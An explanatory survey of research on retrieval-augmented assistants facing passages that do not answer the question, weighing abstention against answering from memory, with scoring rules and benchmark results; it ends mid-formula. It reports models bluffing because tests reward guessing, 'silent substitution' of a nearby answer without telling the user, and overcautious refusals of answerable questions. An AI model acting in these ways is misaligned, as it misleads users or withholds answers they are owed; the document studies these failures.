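# When retrieved sources do not answer the question: should an AI abstain or answer something nearby?

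## What happens when the passage found does not answer the question

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that receives passages from a search before or while it writes an answer. Companies build these assistants because a model alone has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at some date and leaves out private material such as a client's files or a shop's returns policy. A search can supply the missing text. Often, though, it returns an adjacent passage, one on the topic of the question that does not contain the answer. The assistant can then decline, answer from memory, answer a slightly different question, explain what is missing, or search again.

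### How the assistant finds its passages

The work starts before anyone has asked a question. A program cuts the documents into chunks of a workable size and stores them in an index. In the dominant design, dense retrieval, a neural network converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings end up with similar lists. When a question q arrives, the system converts it too, and scores each passage p by the inner product of the two lists:

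score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

The system selects the passages with the highest scores. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that embedding the whole collection once, in advance, makes this method fast but limits its precision, because the question and passage don't interact until the final calculation. Older methods, with BM25 as the standard example, match exact words, and many systems run both kinds and merge the two rankings. A slower model, the reranker, may then reorder the top candidates. The system adds the remaining passages to the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer from them.

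The simplest systems run these steps once, in a fixed order, so they cannot recover from a badly worded query. In newer "agentic" assistants, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

None of the basic steps checks that an answer is there. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast semantic search with a web cache. A cache reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page, but a semantic search always returns its top passages, even when the answer is not in the index. Someone who searched a recipe collection for the melting point of tungsten would still get recipes. The ranking shows which passages are closest to the question, but not whether they are close enough to answer it.

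### Why similarity favours the near miss

A passage that answers a question usually shares the question's names and vocabulary, but so does almost every other passage on the same subject. Similarity is therefore good at finding passages on the right topic and much worse at identifying which ones answer the question. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with a very crude signal, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. They used SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension collection in which annotators wrote some questions to be about a passage but unanswerable from it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, word overlap scored 0.993 at telling answerable questions from unrelated ones, but only 0.573 at telling them from the annotators' unanswerable questions.

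Embeddings capture more than shared words, but they have much of the same problem. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores retrievers gave to pairs of documents that differed in one controlled respect. With everything else equal, the better retrievers scored the document with the answer higher. But they also scored documents higher for being short, repeating the name in the question, putting it near the top, or spelling it exactly as the question did.

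The team then built pairs of documents in which these preferences favored the one without the answer. For the question of who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. Across 250 such pairs, eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of cases. The team designed the pairs to provoke failure, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary search goes wrong. They do show that the presence of an answer has some effect on the score, but that a few superficial features together can easily outweigh it.

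A retriever can also favour passages that contain a familiar answer. Retrievers are built from language models that already encode many facts, and Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether those facts affect the ranking. They had eight retrievers score two sentences. One expressed the relation in the question but gave an unfamiliar answer, and the other contained the familiar answer but expressed a different relation. If the question is where someone was born, for example, the second sentence might name the expected city as the place where that person worked. The more probability the underlying model assigned to the familiar answer, the further the scores shifted towards the sentence containing it. The correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.30, and the sentences came from templates, but the shift was in the same direction for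 all eight retrievers.

Tables make a cleaner test, because two tables can have the same column headings and differ only in their rows. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 209 questions with a family of similar tables, only one of which answers it. The best dense retriever ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% of the questions, but ranked the answering table first for only 18.2%, roughly what a random pick within the right family would achieve. One example is a question about which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table for that quarter scores 0.88, while a table covering other periods scores 0.89 because it contains the figure of 14 days. The gap persisted in a smaller set of naturally occurring tables, where one retriever reached the right family for 94.8% of questions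 and the right table for 14.3%. The way the team altered the similar tables is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

*From Topical Relevance to Answerability* (Qin, An and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that better retrievers can make this problem worse in conversational search, where each question depends on the turns before it. The paper measures how often the top-ranked passage shares more words with the query than any passage that answers it. In one collection of conversations, the share rose from 18.38% with a plain dense retriever to 27.92% with the strongest specialised one. In a second collection it rose only from 8.27% to 9.31%, and a comparison of two retrievers is weak evidence of a trend. The proposed cause is still plausible: training rewards agreement with the whole conversation, and most of a conversation establishes the topic. In one of the paper's examples, the user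 asks whether the subject of the conversation has inspired any other media, and the only passage that answers is ranked 27th, so an assistant that reads the top five or ten would miss it.

Checking whether each retrieved source can answer the question can reduce the problem. When Tian and colleagues added a reranking step that explicitly assessed this for tables, the answering table came first for 57.4% of the questions, up from 18.2%. For the other 42.6%, a table that did not answer the question still came first.

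### From relevance to sufficient context

Since at least 2019, search evaluation has had a grade for passages that seem to be on the subject of a query but do not answer it. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, employs assessors to grade what search systems return. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-point scale on which such a passage gets a 1, "Related". A passage gets a 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, a 2 if the answer is there but unclear or buried, and a 0 if it has nothing to do with the query.

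The organisers kept the scale the following year. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) counts "Related" passages as irrelevant in measures that need a yes-or-no judgement. The track for retrieval-augmented generation still uses the grade but treats it differently. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, by Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), reserves it for text that offers general but non-specific information. The track's automated pipeline uses "Related" passages as well as better ones to compile the facts that a good answer should contain. A passage that counts as a search failure can therefore still contain information worth including in an answer.

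A grade applies to one passage, but an assistant usually reads several together. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a test for the whole set, designed to separate retrieval errors from model errors. The retrieved text is sufficient for a question if and only if the information in it makes at least one answer plausible. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. It need not be true, so a passage with a wrong date can be sufficient. An assistant in use has no answer key, but it can still apply the test because the test doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

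In their example, a context containing only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born, even though it mentions a city and a birth in the right family. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The definition allows a reader to chain up to four such steps, but not to supply a missing fact.

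When a question is ambiguous, Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient if it distinguishes the possible meanings and answers the question for each. For example, if someone asks what sport Mia plays, a context is sufficient if it describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. When the context itself is ambiguous, it is insufficient unless something in it resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about a train from Paris to Marseille does. That inference requires some geography that the text doesn't state, so the test allows ordinary background knowledge. A context can still fail when the question requires specialised knowledge that the context lacks.

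A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains the error and lists its usual causes is very relevant but doesn't help answer the question.

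### A faulty laptop and five responses

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's assistant, "How long do I have to return a faulty laptop I bought in your shop?" The search finds one passage on returns: "Online orders: you can return any item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund."

The passage and the question both concern the time limit for returning goods to the same retailer. But the passage covers online orders, and the customer went to a shop. It also contains nothing specific to faults, for which the retailer may well have a different rule. The context is therefore insufficient by Joren and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues would class this as missing coverage, where the retrieved text is relevant to part of the question but the rest has no support. Answering "30 days" is especially tempting here because it has exactly the form of the answer the customer wants. The assistant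 has five options.

| Response | What the assistant writes or does |
|---|---|
| Abstention | "I can't find how long you have to return a faulty laptop bought in a shop." |
| Answer from parametric knowledge | "Laptops normally carry a one-year guarantee, so you have twelve months from the date of purchase." |
| Silent substitution | "You can return an online order within 30 days of delivery for a full refund." |
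| Disclosed alternative | "I can't find the rule for faulty goods bought in a shop. For online orders the limit is 30 days from delivery, but that may not apply to you." |
| Further search | It searches again for "faulty goods bought in store" and replies after reading the results. |

The answer from parametric knowledge at least addresses the customer's question and may be correct. But the retailer's documents do not support it, and the customer cannot tell that from the wording.

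Silent substitution means answering a different question from the one asked without telling the user. In the laptop case, the reply is true and the passage supports it, but it applies to online purchases. A customer who reads it quickly may take 30 days as the limit for the laptop and, if the shop's limit is actually 14 days, come back too late. In a related error, the assistant drops the word "online" and writes "You have 30 days to return your laptop," which answers the customer's question but makes a claim the passage does not support.

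The disclosed alternative gives the same fact about online orders but first tells the customer that their question remains unanswered. If a second search also finds only the online policy, the assistant still has to choose among the other four responses, and the customer has waited longer.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree. A full abstention may begin with "I don't know". A partial one mixes refusal and answer, as when a model says it cannot answer and then guesses. The survey excludes ignoring or reframing the question, and counts both as failures to follow instructions. By that definition, silently answering a different question is an error and does not count as abstention.

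The disclosed alternative is harder to classify. It declines the original question, as an abstention does, and then answers a different one. This resembles reframing, except that the customer knows about it. Their definition does not settle which of the two it is, so there is good reason to treat it as a separate category. Silent substitution is also absent from the options that Chen and colleagues list for a system with doubtful evidence: answer, retrieve again, widen the search to the live web, or abstain.

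### The facts in dispute

The disagreement about the other four responses is partly about what an assistant owes its user, but much of it is about facts, such as how often assistants answer a nearby question in place of the one asked. If models given the online-orders passage nearly always detect that it doesn't match the question, a strict rule against answering would mostly keep customers from getting good answers.

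People also disagree about whether a system can tell that its passages lack the answer. An instruction to abstain or to disclose the gap helps little if the assistant cannot detect the gap. Another disagreement is about how the reader will respond. The customer might notice the word "online" and ask again, or might go home and wait three weeks.

Many assistants attach citations, and software can compare each statement with its source. This check may still miss a well-supported statement that answers a question the user didn't ask. Developers could try to train models out of this fault, but it is uncertain whether a model can learn to decline the laptop question without also learning to decline when the in-store policy in the prompt answers the question.

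## The case for declining to answer

A retailer connects an assistant to its own policies so that customers can rely on the replies as the retailer's word. Citations strengthen that impression by pointing to the document where the retailer made the commitment. Supporters of abstention argue that the replies have this authority only when the documents support them. If the documents don't cover faulty laptops bought in a shop, any answer about them is the model's guess, but the customer will still take it for the retailer's policy.

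*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) argues that commercial products built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) should decline to answer when their documents don't contain the answer. The paper says that the answers carry the authority of the document collection, and that buyers expect a product to "answer from my documents or say you cannot." On this view even a correct guess is a fault, because the user can't tell it from an incorrect one, and because a model that guesses well about famous people may invent the terms of a private contract it never saw in training.

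The survey by Wen and colleagues also lists irrelevant or insufficient context as a reason to abstain. Its formal framework scores whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response fit human values. A zero on any of these calls for a full refusal, so a model should decline a question it has no basis for answering, even if it is confident.

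A study by do Rosario and colleagues tested whether three AI products decline to answer when their documents lack the answer. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and later found that 18 of the documents did not state the fact in question. Over three rounds, Google's product answered those 18 questions 98.1% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's 16.7%. The Google and OpenAI products had an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, and CustomGPT.ai's did not. Eighteen questions are too few to show whether OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's rates really differ, but the gap between those rates and Google's is far too large to be chance. Across the whole test, all three products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered.

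### A tax assistant built to decline

Tax administration is one field where developers have designed tools to abstain. Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, describes an assistant for analysts who interpret tax guidance. It searches 298 public documents from the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York. It is designed to abstain on the reasoning that a wrong reading of the rules can spread into an audit or a letter to a taxpayer, and so do more harm than no reading.

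The system declines to answer if the best passage's similarity score is below a fixed threshold. Otherwise, the model receives instructions to use only the retrieved passages and to state any limits in the evidence. A program then checks that every paragraph of the answer cites a document and page. If a citation is missing, the model tries again, and the system declines after repeated failures.

Shanivendra tested the system on 55 analyst-style questions. Human review found that the cited text fully supported the claim in 94.5% of cases and that 1.8% of claims had no evidence. The system scored 88% for correctly abstaining when the documents held no information. These are good results for a small model (Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters), but 55 questions is a small test. Shanivendra also compared the design with ordinary systems only in words and did not run one on the same questions.

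The similarity threshold also does little to keep out adjacent passages. It will filter out the results for a question about something the collection never mentions. But a question about California's residency rule could retrieve New York's with a high score, just as the laptop question retrieves the policy for online orders. The citation check would not help either, since it only checks whether a citation is present and properly formatted. The system then depends on the model detecting the mismatch.

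### When a guess is worth making

Few people would want an assistant to decline whenever it has any doubt. How sure it should be before it answers depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a simple scoring rule can turn this into an exact threshold.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. Let p be the probability that the assistant's answer is right. If it answers, it scores 1 with probability p and −c with probability 1 − p, so on average it can expect:

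expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

Abstaining always scores 0. Answering is therefore better only if p(1 + c) − c is greater than 0, which means:

p > c / (1 + c)

The table applies the rule to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty c | Threshold c/(1 + c) | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
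| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. But if one mistake cancels three correct answers, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return something to the shop. The assistant has found only the online policy, which allows 30 days, and there is a 60% chance that the shop's policy is the same. "30 days" is a reasonable guess if the customer is just curious, but if they could lose the price of a laptop by coming back too late, the penalty is much higher and the assistant should decline.

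The idea comes from pattern recognition. A machine that reads handwritten digits, for instance, can pass an illegible one to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting an input and analysed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a modern version of Chow's rule. An error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a smaller penalty d, and the machine should give its most probable answer only if the probability exceeds 1 − d. The threshold above is the same rule on a different scale. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + c. Dividing both by 1 + c gives an error penalty of 1 and a rejection penalty of d = 1/(1 + c), so the threshold 1 − d is c/(1 + c).

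The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out that a penalty gives a model an incentive to be careful but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. They trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release, in experiments that used no retrieved documents. On one set of trivia questions, the component released answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and the error rate among released answers was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On a second set, the component again beat the filter but scored worse than a system that declined every question.

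The threshold rule also leaves out part of the argument from authority, because it depends only on whether an answer is right. Under it, a model that is 95% sure from memory should answer even at a penalty of 3. Do Rosario and colleagues, who used a penalty of 4, avoided this by applying the full penalty to any answer to the 18 unsupported questions, even a correct one. Google's product gave 53 answers to those questions, 33 correct and 20 wrong. If correct answers had earned their usual point, the product would have scored 33 − 20 = 13 at a penalty of 1, better than abstaining, and 33 − 80 = −47 at a penalty of 4. For public facts like these, then, the case for declining needs either a high penalty or the further principle that an unsupported answer is wrong in itself. Do Rosario and colleagues expect memory to do much worse on private documents, which is plausible, but they did not test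 it.

### Tests that reward guessing

Models guess readily even though declining is often the better choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". That is the rule above with c = 0, under which a model can never gain by abstaining. Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which models to release, so they select for models that guess. The paper, whose lead author works at OpenAI, compares these models to students who bluff in an exam. Search does not remove the incentive, because a test scored this way still rewards guessing when the search does not produce a confident answer.

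The team's later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds measurements. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, two OpenAI models produced these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered more than three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. Deducting anything more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy did not reflect less knowledge, since when both models were told to make their best guess, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

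*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) found similar reversals when it rescored published results from four groups of models. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% once the penalty passed 0.834.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four. GPT-5's dropped from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models improved as well. The experiment shows how scoring affects a developer's incentive to make models abstain. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two scoring systems, so the experiment can't show how much of the guessing in current models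 comes from the tests.

They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Some school and university entrance exams already do this, including India's JEE. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and the same test can measure both behaviors. But stating the scoring is not enough by itself. The team told the four models how much credit they would get for abstaining. At 75% or 90% credit, which creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models without the consistency check still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

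Mainstream tests have changed little. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, and only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users, gave any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench's grading guide could rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of eight widely cited tests. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four more, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still gave no credit for declining. Those four date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the newest tests.

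Evaluations outside the standard benchmarks have changed more. Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, and Do Rosario and colleagues applied penalties to commercial retrieval products. But these measures only supplement the accuracy scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that such additions will not be enough while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

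### What declining costs

A system that declines more often withholds some correct answers along with the wrong ones, and a falling error count can hide this. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a method may make fewer errors per question submitted only because it answers fewer questions. Suppose one assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while another answers 50 of them and gets 10 wrong. The second makes half as many errors, but its answers are no more reliable, and it gives 40 fewer correct ones.

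Shanivendra accepts this loss for the tax system. When the system declines, a human analyst who can read the documents takes over the decision, and in tax work an admission of uncertainty is often better than a misleading answer. This argument is convincing when the user is a trained analyst, but less convincing when the user is a customer with nobody to ask. The threshold rule can accommodate both cases because the penalty for a wrong answer can vary with the stakes. Kalai and colleagues illustrate how stakes differ by contrasting a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. But someone has to choose the threshold. As they acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, so the developer has to guess.

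Critics also worry that assistants will refuse too much. An assistant that declined every question would never give a wrong answer, and Wen and colleagues report that training on examples of abstention can make models refuse questions they should answer. Supporters can reply that such refusals break the rule. Under the scoring above, an assistant gives up a point when it declines a question it would have answered correctly, so refusing every question is the best policy only for a system whose answers are rarely good enough. It takes measurement to find out how often real systems refuse when the passages contain the answer, and how often they answer correctly when the passages don't.

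A harder problem is that the rule scores abstention as 0, as if the user went without an answer. But the customer with the faulty laptop might turn to a forum, or to a chatbot that guesses freely. If that leaves the customer worse off by an amount a, abstaining scores −a, and the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With c = 3 and a = 0.5, the assistant should answer if it is at least 62.5% confident, down from 75%.

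Do Rosario and colleagues reply in part that correct abstention lowers a product's accuracy but not users' trust in it. A customer who gets bad advice from a forum has no reason to blame the shop, and may believe the assistant the next time it does answer. This protects the retailer more clearly than the customer, though. Neither their study nor Shanivendra's followed users after a refusal, so the size of a is unknown. It is probably small for tax analysts, who would open the documents next, and larger for the public.

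Even with the right threshold, the rule determines only when to decline. It has no separate category for a true answer to a different question. Kalai and colleagues (2025) mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobile phones. They note that their definition of an error does not cover this case, because the problem depends on something outside the question and the response.

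The scoring rule also gives a refusal the same score regardless of what accompanies it. "I can't find the rule for faulty goods bought in a shop" scores 0 whether or not the assistant also mentions the 30 days for online orders, so comparing those two replies requires a score for the extra information. Shanivendra's system already allows the longer reply. When it has partial evidence, it may show the analyst the most relevant passages and explain why they do not fully answer the question.

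## The case for answering anyway

When a search fails, a language model still has its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Supporters of answering anyway argue that a failed search doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, and that the model should use its parametric knowledge when there is good reason to trust it. They argue that an assistant that answers only from retrieved documents often withholds an answer it could have given.

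*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested how often a model withholds correct answers when told to rely only on retrieved passages. Without any passages, the model correctly answered 83.7% of a set of questions about well-known subjects. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined all 147 times. With ordinary search results, it was about six points less accurate than with none, because it declined questions when the search had not found the answer. Asked what team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. The comparison is not exact, since the model needed a different instruction when it had no passages, and models remember famous subjects best. But the results still show that the model declined questions it could answer from memory.

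In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in small open models with about 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning but did not contain the answer. The models then refused more of the questions they could reliably answer from memory. When they did answer, they were less accurate than without the passages, and also overconfident. A model that is allowed to answer from memory therefore also has to recognise when the passages don't help and ignore them.

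### Correct answers from insufficient context

The main evidence for answering anyway comes from Joren and colleagues, who defined sufficient context and measured what models do without it. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller, open Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024, on three sets of questions. FreshQA contains questions whose answers change over time, along with web pages that people chose as sources. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, and HotpotQA mixes such questions with simpler ones.

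To sort the questions, the team showed Gemini 1.5 Pro each question with its retrieved text, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the text was enough to answer it. The prompt included one worked example and told the model to break the question into steps before deciding. Gemini's labels matched those of human experts in 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases. Gemini also compared each reply with the known answer and marked it as correct, abstaining or wrong.

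Joren and colleagues report that models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Their detailed results show a wider spread:

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

The prompt told the models to answer only from the search results, so many of these correct answers broke the instruction. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o answered 59.5% of questions correctly with insufficient context, not far below its 71.9% with sufficient context. In a talk about the paper, the team said that an assistant that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, that rule would have withheld about three correct answers for every five questions with insufficient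 context.

They sorted the correct answers into eight types, some of which support answering anyway much better than others. Some answers were right by luck. A blind guess is right about half the time when the question is whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year, or which of two bands has more members. A model can also get lucky on an ambiguous question. One question asked for the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain* without specifying which cast member, so a model could be right by picking the cast member the question's writer had in mind.

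For other answers, the model combined the passages with its memory. One question asked which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages named the actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to supply the role from memory. It needed both sources, and would have missed the answer if it had declined or ignored the passages. In one other type, the model inferred a missing link from fragments, and in another it worked through an unusually long chain of facts. A further type came from mistakes in labelling or grading. The last type was questions the model could already answer without search, and the team believes these explain most of the correct answers.

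The models did much worse on harder questions. The 115 hand-labelled cases were challenging questions that depended on their context, and 52 of them had insufficient context. GPT-4o was right on 23.1% of those 52 and wrong on 15.4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each right on 9.6%, and wrong on 40.4% and 36.5% respectively. If each wrong answer cancels a correct one, those two models would have scored higher by declining all 52.

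### Newer models when the search fails

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 questions generated automatically from recent Wikipedia articles. A fifth of the questions contained a false premise, and the prompt encouraged the models to say "I don't know" when appropriate. The table shows what four of the eight models did when the search missed at least one of the documents needed. The last column is the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancelled out that many correct ones, the model would have done equally well by declining every question.

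| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.4% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 31.0% | 30.6% | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 0.9 |

GPT-5's answers were worth having unless one mistake did more harm than about three correct answers did good. Llama 4 Scout would have done better to decline every question, even if a mistake did only as much harm as one correct answer did good.

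These figures overstate how much the models could answer from memory, however, because a search counted as a failure could still return the answer. Do and colleagues separately examined questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and for which the search also failed. GPT-5 still answered 53.7% of these correctly, excluding questions with false premises. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents in the results contained the answer, or enough clues for the model to infer or recall it.

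A cleaner measure counts only the questions that a model had already answered correctly without searching. When the search then failed, the eight models still gave the correct answer in 68.2% to 90% of cases, again excluding false-premise questions. The four that reason at length before replying did best, at 82.1% or more. Even the best model lost about a tenth of its correct answers when the search results were poor, but the model in *In RAG We Trust?*, which was told to use only the passages it was given, lost all of them.

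### How retrieval affects abstention

Answering from memory is safe only if the model can detect when its memory lacks the answer, and Joren and colleagues also found evidence that search results make models less likely to abstain. With retrieved text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that any text, useful or not, may make a model more confident.

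Part of that fall was what a user would want. Gemini's 100% abstention rate comes from FreshQA, where declining without a search is sensible because the answers change. The retrieved pages were sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, so a model that abstained exactly when the context was insufficient would have declined 22.6% of them. Gemini declined a similar share, 18.6%, but its many wrong answers on insufficient context show that it often answered questions it should have declined.

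Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search results were insufficient, and these may be harder. But a 56-point gap is still too wide to dismiss. A model like this would do better to ignore its search results or decline to answer.

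A newer test seems at first to contradict the finding that retrieval reduces abstention. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about the video game *Minecraft*, which regularly gains new items. The models could use their own knowledge and search a copy of the game's wiki from the end of March 2025. For 300 of the questions, the answer appeared only on pages created after that date. The team also asked these questions without a search, to check whether any models had learned the answers in training. On average, the models said they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without a search and 56.4% of the time with five retrieved passages.

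The difference lies mostly in the questions. As Thakur and colleagues point out, Joren and colleagues used only questions that have answers, so some of their models abstained less because the search had given them what they needed. The *Minecraft* figures cover only questions that neither source could answer. On those questions, the passages made models more willing to admit ignorance, but the models still failed to admit it more than 40% of the time. Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with the result, so there is little sign that progress since 2024 has solved the problem.

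Some of the failures show how a model's memory can mislead. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the item was too recent to appear in the searchable pages. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists, so it would provide 0 points, and then gave the figure for golden horse armour. The model had no basis for denying that the item existed, only a lack of any prior information about it.

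### When caution goes too far

A developer might respond to such errors by choosing a more cautious model, but *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model can also decline questions that its sources answer. The team wrote 54 questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each question came with passages that answered it, mixed with related ones that did not. They then counted how often each model declined to answer, and repeated the test in an English translation.

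| Model | Declined in Japanese | Declined in English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

With 54 questions, each refusal adds almost two percentage points to a model's refusal rate, so small differences mean little. Claude's rate is too high to explain that way. It refused 20 questions in English and 8 when the same set was asked in Japanese, so its refusals depended on the language as well as the evidence. Some models also declined when the answer was in a table that the team had split across several passages.

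Claude's caution did help on a companion set in which declining was the right response. It scored 95.0% in Japanese and 96.7% in English, the best result of the 15 models, while GPT-5 scored 90.0% and 93.3%. On average, Claude scored about 4 points higher than GPT-5 on the questions it should have declined and about 19 points lower on those it should have answered. The test shows that a model's general tendency to decline is a poor substitute for judging each question, but it can't measure the value of memory because everything in it is fictional.

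### Combining context and confidence

Joren and colleagues propose a compromise called selective generation. The assistant drafts an answer whether or not the context is sufficient, and a separate component determines whether to release it, based on the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its draft.

For an open model such as Gemma, the system samples 20 answers and prompts the model five times to judge whether each is correct. The confidence score is the share of "correct" verdicts. This would be expensive with a commercial model, so the system instead prompts that kind of model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. The label for whether the retrieved text is sufficient comes from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that is cheaper to run than Gemini. FLAMe processes the text in pieces, and the system treats the whole text as sufficient if any one piece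 is. This can miss sufficient text when the answer depends on facts from two different pieces.

A logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, then combines the two signals. Let k be the model's confidence, and let s be 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it is not. The estimated chance that the answer is not wrong is:

f = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁k + w₂s))

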